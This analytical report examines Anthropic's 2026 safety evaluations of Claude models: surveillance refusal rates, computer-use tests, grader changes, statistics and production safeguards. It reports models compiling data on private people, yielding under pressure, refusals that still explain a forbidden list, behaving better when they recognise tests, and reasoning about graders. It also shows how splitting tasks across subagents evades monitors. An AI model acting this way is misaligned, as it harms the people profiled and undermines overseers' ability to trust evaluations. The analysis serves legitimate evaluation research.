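The Haiku 5.5 summary includes a multi-turn test on elections, in which simulated users try to get help with deceiving or intimidating voters. According to Anthropic, the model behaved appropriately throughout 99% of conversations on the API, the highest score of any recent Claude model, compared with 93% for Haiku 4.5. This improvement is a poor guide to how the model handles surveillance, because a request for false information about voting is often recognisable on its own, while a request to organise a table of names may not be.

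Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, is the closest comparison for judging whether Anthropic repaired the weakness in the Mythos line. Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 can't show this because they are different models with different predecessors. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2 again shares one underlying model with Fable. If it scored near 96% on the same surveillance cases, the drop would look like a fault in one release that Anthropic had corrected. A score near 73% would suggest a lasting change in how these models handle surveillance conversations, especially given the regression in Opus 5.5.

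## Surveillance tasks given to computer-using agents

The tests on which Mythos 5.1 did worse than its predecessor measure what a model writes in a conversation. A model used as an agent operates browsers and other software, so it can carry out a surveillance project that a chat model could only help with.

In a chat, a user who wants to profile a group has to find the posts, paste them in, ask for labels and put the results together. An agent can do all of this after one instruction. If a user asks for a table of everyone who has criticised a company online, with each person's occupation, the agent searches, opens pages, copies entries and fills in rows. Each action is ordinary, but the agent chooses the actions itself, and the profiles build up in a file it is writing.

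The user doesn't need to split the task into steps, because the agent does that. The model may also have fewer chances to refuse, since there are no later messages to reveal the purpose. But the first instruction has to contain enough for the agent to do the whole job, so the purpose is often easier to see at the start than in a conversation where the user splits up the task.

The agent also sees the material it works on, which a chat model often does not. The pages it opens soon show whether they belong to companies or to private people. This helps only if the agent stops partway through the task, and by then it has already collected some of the data.

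### A test with 112 harmful tasks

Anthropic tests whether its models refuse surveillance and other harmful tasks in an evaluation it calls malicious computer use. The model controls a computer in a closed-off test environment through the screen and typed commands. Testers give it 112 harmful tasks in three risk areas: surveillance and unauthorized data collection, generating and distributing harmful content, and scaled abuse. The test runs without the extra safeguards used in production, and the score is the share of attempts the model refuses.

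Opus and Sonnet models attempt each task twice, once with thinking (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) and once without, for a total of 224 attempts per model. According to Anthropic, the Mythos models attempt the tasks only with thinking, which gives 112 attempts if each task runs once.

The refusal rate does not show how far a model got with the tasks it accepted. A model that collected a few names and then failed to open the next page would score the same as one that delivered a complete set of profiles. Anthropic also publishes no results for a matching set of harmless computer tasks, so a model could score 100% by refusing everything.

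### The fall from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8

Claude Opus 4.7 refused 89.29% of attempts, and its successor, Opus 4.8, refused 81.70%. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to Opus 4.8 being more willing to start a task without checking whether its purpose might be harmful. For example, it more often treated requests that involved collecting public data as plain technical tasks.

Such requests are easy to misjudge because research and surveillance involve the same technical steps. The word "public" describes only where the data came from, not whether the writers agreed to have their posts compiled into profiles.

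The drop is surprising because reviewers had praised how Opus 4.8 handled surveillance conversations. In the published example, though, the model refused to build a classifier for religion and ideology that the user openly described. A data collection task can consist entirely of technical instructions, which give the model no stated purpose to question.

Another agent test supports this explanation. Anthropic gave its models 61 harmful cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, its programming tool, and ran each one ten times. The requests included ones for malware and for software that monitors people without their consent. Opus 4.8 refused 95.08% of the time, compared with 91.15% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 had evidently not become less careful with every kind of agent task, and its weakness may have been limited to harmful work that looked routine.

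### Could the fall be due to chance?

Anthropic gives no margin of error for the computer use test, but the published rates allow an estimate. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two models' refusal rates and n the number of attempts by each. If all the attempts are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

With rates of 0.8929 and 0.8170 and 224 attempts per model, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 6.5 points. The measured gap is 7.6 points, or 17 refusals, so it would just count as statistically significant.

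However, each model faced the same 112 tasks twice, so the attempts are not independent and the true margin is wider, as with the repeated runs in the Opus 4.6 tests. If the two runs always agreed, each model would in effect have made only 112 attempts, the margin would grow to about 9.2 points, and the gap would no longer be significant.

The real margin is 6.5 × √(1 + ρ) points, where ρ is the correlation between the two runs (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always agree). The margin exceeds the gap once ρ passes about 0.37, a correlation that would not be unusual for two runs of the same model on the same task.

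This calculation still leaves out the precision gained by testing both models on the same tasks. A task-by-task comparison accounts for both this and the repeated runs. For each of the 112 tasks, an analyst would count how many of the two attempts each model refused and subtract one count from the other. The spread of these differences would give the margin of error.

Anthropic's published totals fit very different task-by-task results. At one extreme, Opus 4.8 refused one time fewer than Opus 4.7 on each of 17 tasks and matched it on the rest. The margin of error would then be only about 3.3 points, and the drop in refusals would be clear. At the other extreme, the two models failed on entirely different tasks, nearly always in both runs. The margin of error would then be about 10 points, and the drop could easily be chance.

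The first case is probably closer to the truth, since models from the same company tend to have difficulty with the same tasks. Anthropic's explanation is also evidence, beyond the totals, of a real change. Only results for individual tasks could confirm it, and they would also show how many of the 17 lost refusals involved surveillance. If about a third of the tasks involve surveillance, the refusal rate for those tasks fell by somewhere between zero, if none of the losses occurred there, and about 23 percentage points, if all of them did.

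### Later models, up to October 2026

The table gives the refusal rates for later releases. The figures for the 5.5 models come from Anthropic's summary of Claude Haiku 5.5, published in October.

| Model and release | Tasks refused | Change from the previous model in its line |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 81.70% | Down 7.6 points from Opus 4.7 |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | 85.71% | Down 8.0 points from Mythos Preview |
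| Sonnet 5, June 2026 | 84.68% | Down 0.1 points from Sonnet 4.6 |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | 93.75% | Up 12.1 points from Opus 4.8 |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 85.71% in its system card, 87.5% in the October summary | Unchanged, or up 1.8 points from Mythos 5 |
| Opus 5.5, September 2026 | 79.5% | Down 14.3 points from Opus 5 |
| Sonnet 5.5, September 2026 | 79.5% | Down 5.2 points from Sonnet 5 |
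| Haiku 5.5, October 2026 | 82.6% | Up 23.7 points from Haiku 4.5 |

The two figures for Mythos 5.1 differ by two tasks out of 112. The October summary doesn't explain the change, which could come from a new run or from regrading the old one.

The tasks appear to have stayed the same throughout. Anthropic says so in the system cards for Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, each time referring to an earlier card. For Sonnet 5, the evidence comes from the Opus 5 card, where Anthropic describes the tasks as unchanged from Sonnet 5's and repeats the earlier scores of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 exactly. It is unclear from the October summary whether its 112 tasks, which cover the same three areas, are identical to the earlier ones.

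Opus 5.5 shows the largest fall, 14.3 points, and chance probably doesn't explain it. The margin of error would be only about 9 points even if Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 had failed on entirely different tasks, and always in both runs. If the tasks and grading did not change, this regression is better established than the one in Opus 4.8.

In its summary of tests on Opus 5.5 as an agent, Anthropic reports that the model had the highest rate of assisting with permitted security tasks among the models it evaluated, but the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 had assisted with 99.82% of the permitted security requests in the Claude Code test and refused 93.75% of the harmful computer tasks. The two tests use different requests, but together the Opus 5 results make it hard to argue that a helpful agent must accept many more harmful tasks.

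Haiku 5.5 improved the most over its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, which had refused only 58.9% of the tasks. Its lead of about three points over the other two 5.5 models is too small to mean much. The improvement matters partly because Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for browser use and high-volume work, including work as a subagent, a model that does one part of a larger job for another model. A lead agent could break a surveillance project into parts and give each subagent only one, much as a user splits a task across separate conversations. A refusal rate for whole tasks would not show how often subagents completed these parts.

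Anthropic's explanations also suggest that surveillance tasks account for some of the changes in these scores. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, which scored below Mythos Preview, occasionally complied with requests to compile or organise information about individuals. It also found that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 mainly in tasks that involved compiling information to target private individuals or producing fraudulent documents. Opus 4.8 had too readily accepted public data collection, so gathering information about people, or public data more generally, helped explain the score changes in three releases. Opus 5.5 may have lost some of Opus 5's gains on such tasks, especially since it also got worse in surveillance conversations, but its total score is not enough to confirm this.

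### Why Mythos 5.1 did better as an agent

Mythos 5.1 handled surveillance conversations clearly worse than Mythos 5, but it refused at least as many computer tasks. In the October figures, it also refused more of them than any of the three 5.5 models did. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5% of harmful requests in Claude Code, compared with 81.0% to 85.2% for the 5.5 models.

Mythos 5.1 leads Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 by 8.0 points on computer tasks, but this is within the margin of error, which is about 8.1 points even if all the attempts were independent (112 by Mythos 5.1 and 224 by each of the others). With the figure from the September card, the lead shrinks to 6.3 points. Mythos 5.1 also had thinking switched on for every task, while Anthropic's usual score for Opus and Sonnet models averages runs with and without it. If thinking makes a model more likely to detect a harmful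 purpose, part of the lead comes from this difference in the test.

The comparison with Mythos 5 is fairer because both models used thinking throughout. In the September card, Anthropic reports the same refusal rate for Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5. If a third of the tasks concern surveillance, a drop in that area as large as the one in conversations would have lowered Mythos 5.1's overall rate by nearly 8 points, unless the model had improved elsewhere. But the margin of error for two models with 112 attempts each is about 9 points, so the equal rates are only weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 was as careful as Mythos 5 with surveillance tasks.

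If the contrast is real, the tests' design could explain it. The simulated user in a conversation test keeps trying after a refusal, but Anthropic's description of the computer test mentions no user who does so. A model that makes the right decision at first but can be talked out of it would therefore do badly in the conversation test and well in the computer test.

The computer test slightly favours the view that Mythos 5.1 did worse in surveillance conversations because it gave way under pressure later on, rather than because it helped too early. An agent that helps too early would accept more harmful tasks, as Opus 4.8 seems to have done, but Mythos 5.1 accepted no more than its predecessor. This evidence is weak because the conversations and the computer tasks may differ in how openly they state a harmful purpose.

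With a separate refusal rate for the surveillance tasks, the comparison would be more direct but still imprecise. If there are about 37 such tasks and each model attempts them once, the margin of error on the difference between two models with refusal rates near 85% is about 16 points. A test of that size could detect a fall as large as the one in conversations, but it would usually miss a fall of 8 points. Anthropic would need several times as many tasks to measure the smaller fall reliably.

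## How a change of tester or grader moves the score

The 112 computer tasks appear to have stayed the same from one release to the next, but during 2026 Anthropic replaced the simulated user, the grader and some of the test cases in its conversation tests. Older models then received new scores, some very different, although the models had not changed.

### One model, three scores

The largest change came in May 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 and replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.6 as both the simulated user and the grader. Anthropic found the new simulated user noticeably more sophisticated, technically detailed and persuasive, and the new grader more consistent and slightly stricter. It also recalibrated a few rubrics to suit the new grader.

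Anthropic publishes its surveillance scores mostly as charts, so the effect of the change is easier to follow in the suicide and self-harm tests, where the system cards give numbers. A dash in the table means that month's card gives no score for the model.

| Model | February 2026 | April 2026 | May 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 82% (±11) | 64% (±14) | – | – |
| Mythos Preview | – | 94% (±7) | 54% (±14) | 70% (±13) |
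| Sonnet 4.6 | – | 76% (±12) | 70% (±13) | 74% (±9) |
| Opus 4.8 | – | – | 58% (±14) | 61% (±10) |

Opus 4.6 lost 18 points between February and April. Anthropic explains in the system card for Mythos Preview that it had split the grader for these conversations into one for suicide and one for self-harm. It wanted to catch problems that reviewers had noticed in Sonnet 4.6, such as late referrals to crisis services and language that validated a user's reluctance to seek help. The rest of the method stayed the same, so the new grader is the most likely cause of the drop, but the margin of error on the difference is about 17 points, so chance may account for part of the drop.

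Mythos Preview's score fell by 40 points between April and May, which is more than chance can explain, since the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points. Sonnet 4.6 lost only 6 points after the same change of user and grader. As a result, Mythos Preview went from leading Sonnet 4.6 by 18 points to trailing it by 16.

The child safety scores show a smaller version of the same pattern. Mythos Preview's score fell from 98% to 88% between April and May, while Sonnet 4.6's fell from 96% to 95%. A new tester evidently doesn't lower every model's score by the same amount, so readers can't make old and new scores comparable by adding a fixed number of points. The only reliable way to compare them is to run the older model again.

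Mythos Preview's score rose from 54% in May to 70% in June, but Anthropic also changed which runs it counted. In May, it averaged runs with and without thinking, while in the system card for Sonnet 5 it reported the Mythos models with thinking only. If Mythos Preview had also scored 70% with thinking in May, it would have had to score 38% without thinking to average 54%. That is possible, but the 16-point rise is also within the margin of error of about 19 points.

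These differences matter to anyone reading the cards in sequence. On the June self-harm test, Mythos 5 scored 54% and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, scored 70%, a gap within the margin of error. Comparing Mythos 5's June score with the 94% that Mythos Preview scored in April would suggest a much larger drop.

Even scores reported under the same model name can come from different versions of the model. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 70% of the time in a stress test on self-harm, in which the model takes over a real conversation partway through. Anthropic later corrected the figure because it came from an earlier version of Opus 4.5.

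### How a stricter grader changes the gap between models

Graders can reasonably disagree about these conversations. In an article on its testing, Anthropic notes that users' intentions are often ambiguous and the appropriate response is not always clear. A simple model shows how such disagreements affect the scores.

Let P be the share of conversations that a careful expert would pass. Let s be the share of bad conversations that the grader catches, and f the share of good ones that it wrongly fails. The published score is then

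P(1 − f) + (1 − P)(1 − s).

The table applies this formula to two imaginary models. The lenient grader catches half of the bad conversations and never fails a good one. The strict grader catches 90% of the bad ones but also fails 5% of the good ones.

| Model | Expert's pass rate | Score from the lenient grader | Score from the strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 90% | 95% | 86.5% |
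| Newer model | 70% | 85% | 69.5% |

If the developer used the lenient grader one month and the strict grader the next, the older model would seem to lose 8.5 points without changing. The grader also affects the measured gap between the two models, which equals the real gap multiplied by s − f. The real gap is 20 points, but it appears as 10 with the lenient grader and 17 with the strict one. A better grader can therefore reveal a regression that an older one mostly hid, so a drop that first appears after a change of grader may be real.

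This model assumes that the grader makes the same kinds of mistake with both AI models, which may be wrong. For example, if a grader tends to excuse long, careful explanations, it will favour whichever model writes them. Human experts could check for this by grading a sample of each model's conversations without knowing which model took part.

A more persuasive simulated user lowers scores in a different way, by changing what the tested model does. For example, if the simulated user makes five attempts to change the model's mind, raising each attempt's chance of success from 3% to 6% would lower the pass rate from about 86% to 73%.

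Anthropic changed the user, the grader and some of the rubrics together, so its May figures can't show which change lowered Mythos Preview's score most. The company could find out fairly easily if it kept the April conversations. Running the new grader on them would isolate the effect of grading, since the conversations would be identical. Running the old grader on the May conversations would then show how much of the drop came from the new conversations.

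Single-turn scores also changed. In May, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.6 as the grader for those tests. The old grader tended to give scores near the ends of the scale, while the new one used the middle more and so caught moderate violations that the old one might have passed. The share of harmful requests on which Sonnet 4.6 gave a harmful answer rose from 1.47% in April to 1.82% in May and 2.29% in June. These tests use so many prompts that the margins of error are only about a tenth of a percentage point, but a large number of prompts doesn't correct for a change in the grader or in the prompts themselves.

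### When the test cases change

New test cases can move a score even further. In February, Opus 4.6 refused 99.59% of the harmful requests in Claude Code when it had two protective prompts. In April, it refused 83.31%. Anthropic had added 12 harder requests to the original 49, and it reports that older models often failed to refuse the new ones about creating ransomware. (It had also dropped one of the protective prompts for Opus 4.6, after finding that it made no difference.)

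The two published rates allow an estimate of how the model handled the new requests. If Opus 4.6 still refused 99.59% of the original 49, its refusal rate on the other 12 must have been

(61 × 83.31% − 49 × 99.59%) / 12 ≈ 17%.

The model did not become less safe between February and April. The published test had not included these requests, and the February score had made the model look nearly perfect.

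If a developer never changed its tests, models would eventually pass nearly every case, and the scores would stop distinguishing between them. Anthropic retired its harder single-turn tests in May for this reason. A fixed test would also miss new kinds of misuse. These are good reasons to change a test, provided the developer also runs older models on the new version.

In September, Anthropic replaced its tests of influence operations and platform manipulation with a single broader set. It also made grading stricter, so partial help towards a harmful outcome now counts as harmful even if the model stops before completing the request. Anthropic describes this rule only for influence operations. If it also applied to surveillance, Sonnet 5 could fail a conversation like the one in which it wrote a profiling taxonomy but refused to sort any posts with it.

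The most important revision here came with Sonnet 5 at the end of June, when Anthropic substantially changed its tracking and surveillance cases to keep up with new threats and the tactics of people trying to misuse its models. Anthropic doesn't describe which cases it added, removed or rewrote, so the card doesn't show whether the new set is harder.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have no score on the revised surveillance cases in the Sonnet 5 card, and the chart marks them "n/a". Anthropic says it left them out because it had withdrawn both models in response to a US government export-control directive. Both still have scores in areas where the tests had not changed.

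### Did Mythos 5 take the revised surveillance test?

In the September chart, Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, scored 96% on surveillance, and Fable 5.1 scored 73%. If the 96% came from the older test cases, part of the 23-point drop could be due to a harder test.

The 96% probably comes from the revised cases, though the published record is inconclusive. In June, Anthropic left a gap where it had no valid score for these models and explained why. The September card has no such gap or explanation. Anthropic must also have run Fable 5 again by then, because the card includes its score on the new influence test, which didn't exist in June.

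On the other hand, Anthropic evidently reused some old results. Fable 5's core-model scores for harmful single-turn requests, child safety and self-harm are the same in the September card as in the June card. The single-turn rate is 96.94% (±0.21) in both, and a new run would be unlikely to match it to the second decimal place. Anthropic could also have reused a surveillance result from before the revision by mistake.

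In the summary of the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic describes the model's multi-turn behaviour as in line with that of Opus 4.8 but doesn't say whether it had tested Mythos 5 on the new surveillance cases. Anthropic could have removed the doubt with one sentence naming the version of the test behind each score.

Some of the evidence for a regression doesn't depend on the 96%. Reviewers compared the conversations directly and found Mythos 5.1 less reliable than Mythos 5 at keeping to a safety judgement. Opus 5.5 also did worse than Opus 5 on surveillance, and Anthropic released both Opus models after the June revision. If the 96% came from the older cases, the direction of the change would still be credible, but the 23-point figure would not.

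### How far a score can move by chance

Even when two models take exactly the same test, their scores will differ somewhat by chance. Suppose that each model has 100 conversations, and one passes 90% while the other passes 80%. If the conversations are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.8 × 0.2/100) ≈ 9.8 points.

The 10-point gap is barely statistically significant. If these were the models' true pass rates, a test of this size would find a significant difference only about half the time. The developer would need about 200 conversations per model to find one 80% of the time.

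Repeated runs of the same cases make the estimate less precise than this, as in the Opus 4.6 tests. With m runs of each case and a correlation of ρ between them, the margin of error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ten cases, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same case, the margins of error grow by a factor of about 1.9. The 100 conversations contain only as much information as 27 independent ones. The margin on one model's score grows from about 6 points to about 11, and the margin on the gap between 90% and 80% grows to about 19 points, so the gap would no longer be close to significant.

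Writing more cases is therefore more useful than running the same ones again. With 50 cases and two runs of each, the total would still be 100 conversations, but the margin on a single score would be under 7 points. However, policy experts would have to write five times as many specifications.

The number of cases affects how much confidence the 23-point drop in Mythos 5.1 deserves. If each model had 100 surveillance conversations based on ten cases, and conversations from the same case had a correlation of 0.3, the margin on the difference would be about 18 points and the drop would be significant. With five cases and 50 conversations, the margin would be about 26 points and the drop would not be significant. These figures are rough, especially for so few cases, and they don't allow for the precision gained by giving both models the same cases. But they show that the number of separate situations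 in the test matters as much as the number of conversations.

The self-harm test may have only five cases, because Opus 4.6's February margin of error of 11 points fits about 50 independent conversations and Anthropic ran each case ten times. If runs of the same case had a correlation of 0.3, the margin of error on Mythos Preview's 40-point fall would be about 29 points instead of 15. The fall would still be significant, but the evidence that the new tester affected Mythos Preview more than Sonnet 4.6 would be weaker. The similar pattern in child safety gives that evidence some support.

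A reader can't work out the correlation from an overall pass rate. Anthropic could report it, or publish how many runs of each case passed without revealing the case's contents. A drop spread across most cases would suggest a general change in the model, while a drop caused by one or two cases that now failed every time might mean a much narrower fault.

### Testing ten areas at once

Anthropic tests several risk areas for each release, which creates more opportunities for a false alarm. Suppose two models behave equally well in ten areas, and the developer tests each area separately at the 5% level. If the areas are independent, the chance of at least one false difference is

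1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

Half of these false differences would be improvements, so the chance of at least one false regression is about 22%. Over eight releases with ten areas each, a developer could expect about four false differences. A single regression that barely reaches significance is therefore weak evidence of a real change, particularly if nobody had reason to expect it in that area.

A simple correction for testing many areas is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of areas, which gives 0.5% here. With 50 independent conversations per model, a drop from 96% would have to exceed about 19 points to meet that threshold, and the drop to 73% is 23 points. It is therefore unlikely to be a chance result of testing many areas, unless the repeated runs were strongly correlated.

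Mythos 5.1 also did worse than Mythos 5 in three areas. If each drop were significant on its own, chance would be a poor explanation for all three, because with ten independent areas and no real change, three or more false regressions would occur in only about one release in 600. The areas aren't fully independent, since the same training affects all of them, but that also makes a shared cause more plausible.

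The problem is larger in tests with more categories. An outside audit tested Claude models against 205 tenets of the constitution that Anthropic uses in training, in conversations of up to 30 turns. If two equally good models were compared on every tenet at the 5% level, about ten tenets would appear to differ by chance. An overall rate would be less vulnerable to this, but it could hide a real decline on a few privacy tenets.

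The length of those conversations also makes it hard to compare the audit with Anthropic's system cards. A model that behaves properly at 99% of turns would pass about 86% of 15-turn conversations but only about 74% of 30-turn ones, so a lower pass rate in the longer test wouldn't mean the auditors had found worse behaviour. Agreement on how the models rank would be more informative than agreement on their pass rates. An outside auditor can also test old and new models together with the same simulated user and grader, which avoids the problem that makes Anthropic's successive cards hard to compare.

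### When a model recognises the test

Changing the simulated user can also affect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how safely it behaves with real users.

Suppose a model passes 95% of the conversations that it recognises as tests and 75% of the others. If it recognises 60% of all the conversations as tests, it scores 87%. If a more realistic simulated user reduces that share to 20%, the score falls to 79%. The model's behaviour with real users would not change, and the lower score would be closer to it. This may be one reason Mythos Preview's scores dropped in May, though Anthropic does not propose it.

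Some models seem to be recognising tests more often. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 said it might be in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. Its internal activity also appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, so counting only these mentions would underestimate its awareness. Anthropic found that this awareness has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 describes a related tendency for the model to reason about how a grader would score its answers. Anthropic again found modest effects but considers the trend worth watching. A model that tries to satisfy a grader may do well on the rubric but be less careful about what the rubric leaves out. In a surveillance test, for example, it might learn to add a warning about consent and still provide the same help.

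An experiment with Mythos Preview suggests that simulated users will be difficult to disguise as real ones. Anthropic summarized each user and each message in transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code. A model turned the summaries back into full messages, then tried to tell these imitations from the real transcripts. Anthropic repeated this with four models, from Haiku 4.5 to Mythos Preview.

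The more capable models were better at spotting the imitations, and models were improving faster at this than at writing convincing ones. Mythos Preview wrote the more realistic messages, with natural typing errors, long file paths and short, unexplained commands. Haiku 4.5 often took these features as signs of machine writing.

This is a concern for the multi-turn tests, where Opus 4.6 plays the user and the tested model is often newer and more capable. But the experiment doesn't measure how often a model recognises a surveillance test. The judge had instructions to look for imitations and could compare them with real transcripts, while a model in an ordinary test sees only one conversation and has no such instructions. Messages to a programming tool are also very different from an argument about profiling activists.

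Evaluation awareness doesn't obviously explain the drop in Mythos 5.1's score. If awareness makes models more careful, it should raise their scores, so it would explain the drop only if Mythos 5.1 was less aware of the test than Mythos 5. Awareness could also lower scores, because a model convinced it is being tested may decide that no real person is at risk and help more freely. Anthropic's summary findings for these models don't show which effect is stronger in surveillance conversations.

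Anthropic could help answer this by testing both Mythos models on identical surveillance cases with a method it used on Opus 4.6. It inhibited that model's internal representations of being in a test, then examined its behaviour in simulated audits and in tests of deception and sycophancy. If the gap between the Mythos models stayed near 23 points, evaluation awareness would be an unlikely cause of the drop. If the gap closed because Mythos 5's score fell, the older model's advantage would have come mainly from recognising the test.

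## What system prompts and conversation monitors correct

Mythos 5.1's low score on tracking and surveillance is for the core model. Anthropic adds further safeguards before deploying the model, and some of them could stop conversations in which the core model would fail.

### The layers around a model

The system prompt is the simplest layer. It is part of the model's input on every turn, so its instructions still apply at turn ten. A developer can rewrite it in an afternoon without retraining the model. But it only influences the model's decision, and a user can still persuade the model to ignore it.

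The other layers work separately from that decision. A classifier is a second model that screens messages, and sometimes replies, and can block them. A probe is usually a small program that reads the tested model's internal activity while the model processes a conversation. In later review, programs or staff search stored conversations that have ended for signs of misuse. This review can't take back an answer, but it can lead to a ban, as it did for the accounts in OpenAI's reports.

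| Layer | What it examines | When it acts | Included in Anthropic's multi-turn scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Nothing; it instructs the model | Before every reply | Only in the claude.ai scores |
| Classifiers | Messages and replies | During the conversation | No |
| Probes | The model's internal activity | During the conversation | No |
| Later review | Stored conversations | Afterwards | No |

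Most of the classifiers that Anthropic names target harms other than surveillance. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic lists classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, safeguards for cybersecurity, and protection against malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. It also mentions steering the model's responses in unspecified "other areas of harm". According to Anthropic's announcement of the June models, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards send some queries, including harmless ones, to the older Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. For Fable 5.2, the newest model, Anthropic again highlights cybersecurity and biology.

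A classifier built for one subject can also catch problems in another. In child safety tests, Mythos 5.1 occasionally gave technical help with systems for producing or distributing abusive images, and Anthropic found that this happened less often when safeguards such as the cybersecurity classifiers were on. The same classifiers might flag a request for software that secretly reads someone's messages, but they would be much less likely to flag a request to sort a spreadsheet of posts.

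Monitors also need to screen refusals, because a reply can decline a request and still help with it. In an election test, a simulated user repeatedly asked Mythos 5.1 for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept refusing, but its refusals described in prose how to put such a list together. A monitor that only checked whether the model had refused would have passed the conversation.

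Anthropic says the production safeguards helped reduce the regressions in Mythos 5.1, including the one on surveillance, but doesn't say by how much. For cybersecurity, it does publish tests with the safeguards on. In one, an attacking model without safety training gets up to 400 calls to the protected model. The attacker is told when a safeguard blocks it and can return to an earlier point to try something else, and an automated check confirms whether it reached its goal. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. In another test, an outside company, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to seek answers to 200 harmful or dual-use cybersecurity queries and obtained useful information for only two. A surveillance version of either test would be far more informative than a statement that the safeguards helped.

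However good these layers are, monitoring one conversation cannot reveal a task that a user has divided among several.

### Child safety with and without the system prompt

Anthropic publishes figures for both configurations in child safety and in suicide and self-harm. The table gives the appropriate response rate for the core model, then the rate on claude.ai. The first three rows come from Anthropic's May 2026 tests and the rest from its September tests.

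| Model | Child safety: core model, then claude.ai | Self-harm: core model, then claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 83%, 97% | 44%, 72% |
| Opus 4.8 | 91%, 95% | 58%, 78% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 95%, 84% | 70%, 82% |
| Sonnet 5 | 88%, 96% | 63%, 90% |
| Fable 5 | 88%, 98% | 58%, 100% |
| Opus 5 | 86%, 99% | 69%, 90% |
| Fable 5.1 | 84%, 100% | 60%, 94% |

Scores were higher with the system prompt in 13 of the 14 comparisons, often by a wide margin. Fable 5.1 failed 16% of child safety conversations as a core model and none on claude.ai. Reviewers found that the core model sometimes accepted an academic or protective reason for asking about grooming tactics and then gave too much detail. The system prompt strongly reduced this problem.

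Sonnet 4.6 is the exception. Its child safety score was 11 points lower on claude.ai than for the core model, and Anthropic doesn't explain why. The drop is probably real, but not certain. The published margins are 3 points for the core model and 6 for claude.ai, so the margin on the difference is √(3² + 6²), or about 6.7 points, which makes the drop look significant. That margin would grow to about 13 points if Anthropic ran each case ten times and the runs had a correlation of 0.3, though using the same cases in both configurations would narrow it again.

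With the system prompt, Sonnet 4.6 did worse in conversations about child safety but better in those about self-harm. It also became slightly stricter with single messages, doing slightly better on harmful requests overall and refusing 0.91% of harmless ones instead of 0.40%. On single harmful requests about child safety, it scored above 99.9% with and without the prompt. The prompt therefore didn't simply make the model more permissive.

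One possible cause is a mismatch between the prompt and the model. Anthropic describes the May prompt as a near-final version of the one for Opus 4.8 but doesn't specify which prompt the older models received. If Sonnet 4.6 had a prompt written for a different model, some instructions may have had unintended effects. Anthropic could check by removing one instruction at a time and rerunning the same conversations.

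The exception reversed the ranking. Without the prompt, Sonnet 4.6 did best of the three models in the May comparison and Opus 4.7 did worst, but they swapped places on claude.ai. Parents therefore can't rely on core-model scores to judge which product is safer, and developers can't use claude.ai scores to choose a model to build on. Developers also can't assume that a prompt that helps one model will help another.

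The benefit also varies by subject. In September's multi-turn election tests, Mythos 5.1 scored 90% as a core model and 88% on claude.ai, while Sonnet 5 scored 91% and 87%. Both differences are within the margin of error, but neither model showed the large improvements seen in child safety.

### What the prompt does for surveillance

For tracking and surveillance, Anthropic publishes the comparison only in charts and general descriptions. In September, it reported that the claude.ai prompt improved performance across subjects and helped close the gaps that had opened in Mythos 5.1. It named self-harm, child safety and biological weapons as the areas that gained most, but not surveillance, which had one of the largest drops.

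Anthropic says that the system prompt largely resolved failures such as one where the core version of Opus 4.8 accepted an adult's claim, late in a conversation, to be a child's parent. Surveillance requests often depend on similar claims about consent or authority, so a prompt that makes the model compare new claims with earlier messages should help with those requests too.

However, Anthropic says the prompt only partly corrected Mythos 5.1's habits of helping too early and giving in later. These habits may explain the surveillance drop.

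Anthropic linked one change in the system prompt to its surveillance tests. After reviewers criticised Opus 4.8's long refusals, Anthropic strengthened an instruction to keep replies and caveats concise. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a line added to the prompt for Fable 5.1 that instructs Claude to keep responses "focused, brief, and concise". Shorter refusals reveal less, but because of the same instruction the model could skip a useful question about who the subjects are and whether they have agreed.

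System prompts also change often, so a claude.ai score applies only to the version of the prompt that was tested. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with a near-final version of the prompt. If a later edit removed a safety instruction, the published score would no longer apply to the product, even with the same model.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

The protection also increases refusals of benign requests. On single-turn tests, Fable 5.1's harmless response rate rose from 94.67% as a core model to 99.53% on claude.ai, while its over-refusal rate rose from zero to 0.34%. At those rates, the prompt would prevent about 49 harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests and cause three or four refusals per 1,000 benign requests on sensitive subjects.

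This trade is less favorable than it looks because harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones. If one sensitive request in 100 is harmful, then out of 100,000 such requests the prompt would prevent 49 harmful answers and refuse about 337 legitimate requests, or roughly seven for each harmful answer prevented. That may well be worth it when the harm is serious, but it is harder to justify if the harmful answers would mostly have repeated what anyone could find in a library.

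### A detector that reads gradients

A detector that monitors the whole conversation might partly avoid this drawback by reacting only when requests are harmful in combination. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, by researchers at the University of Louisville, tests whether one existing method can do this.

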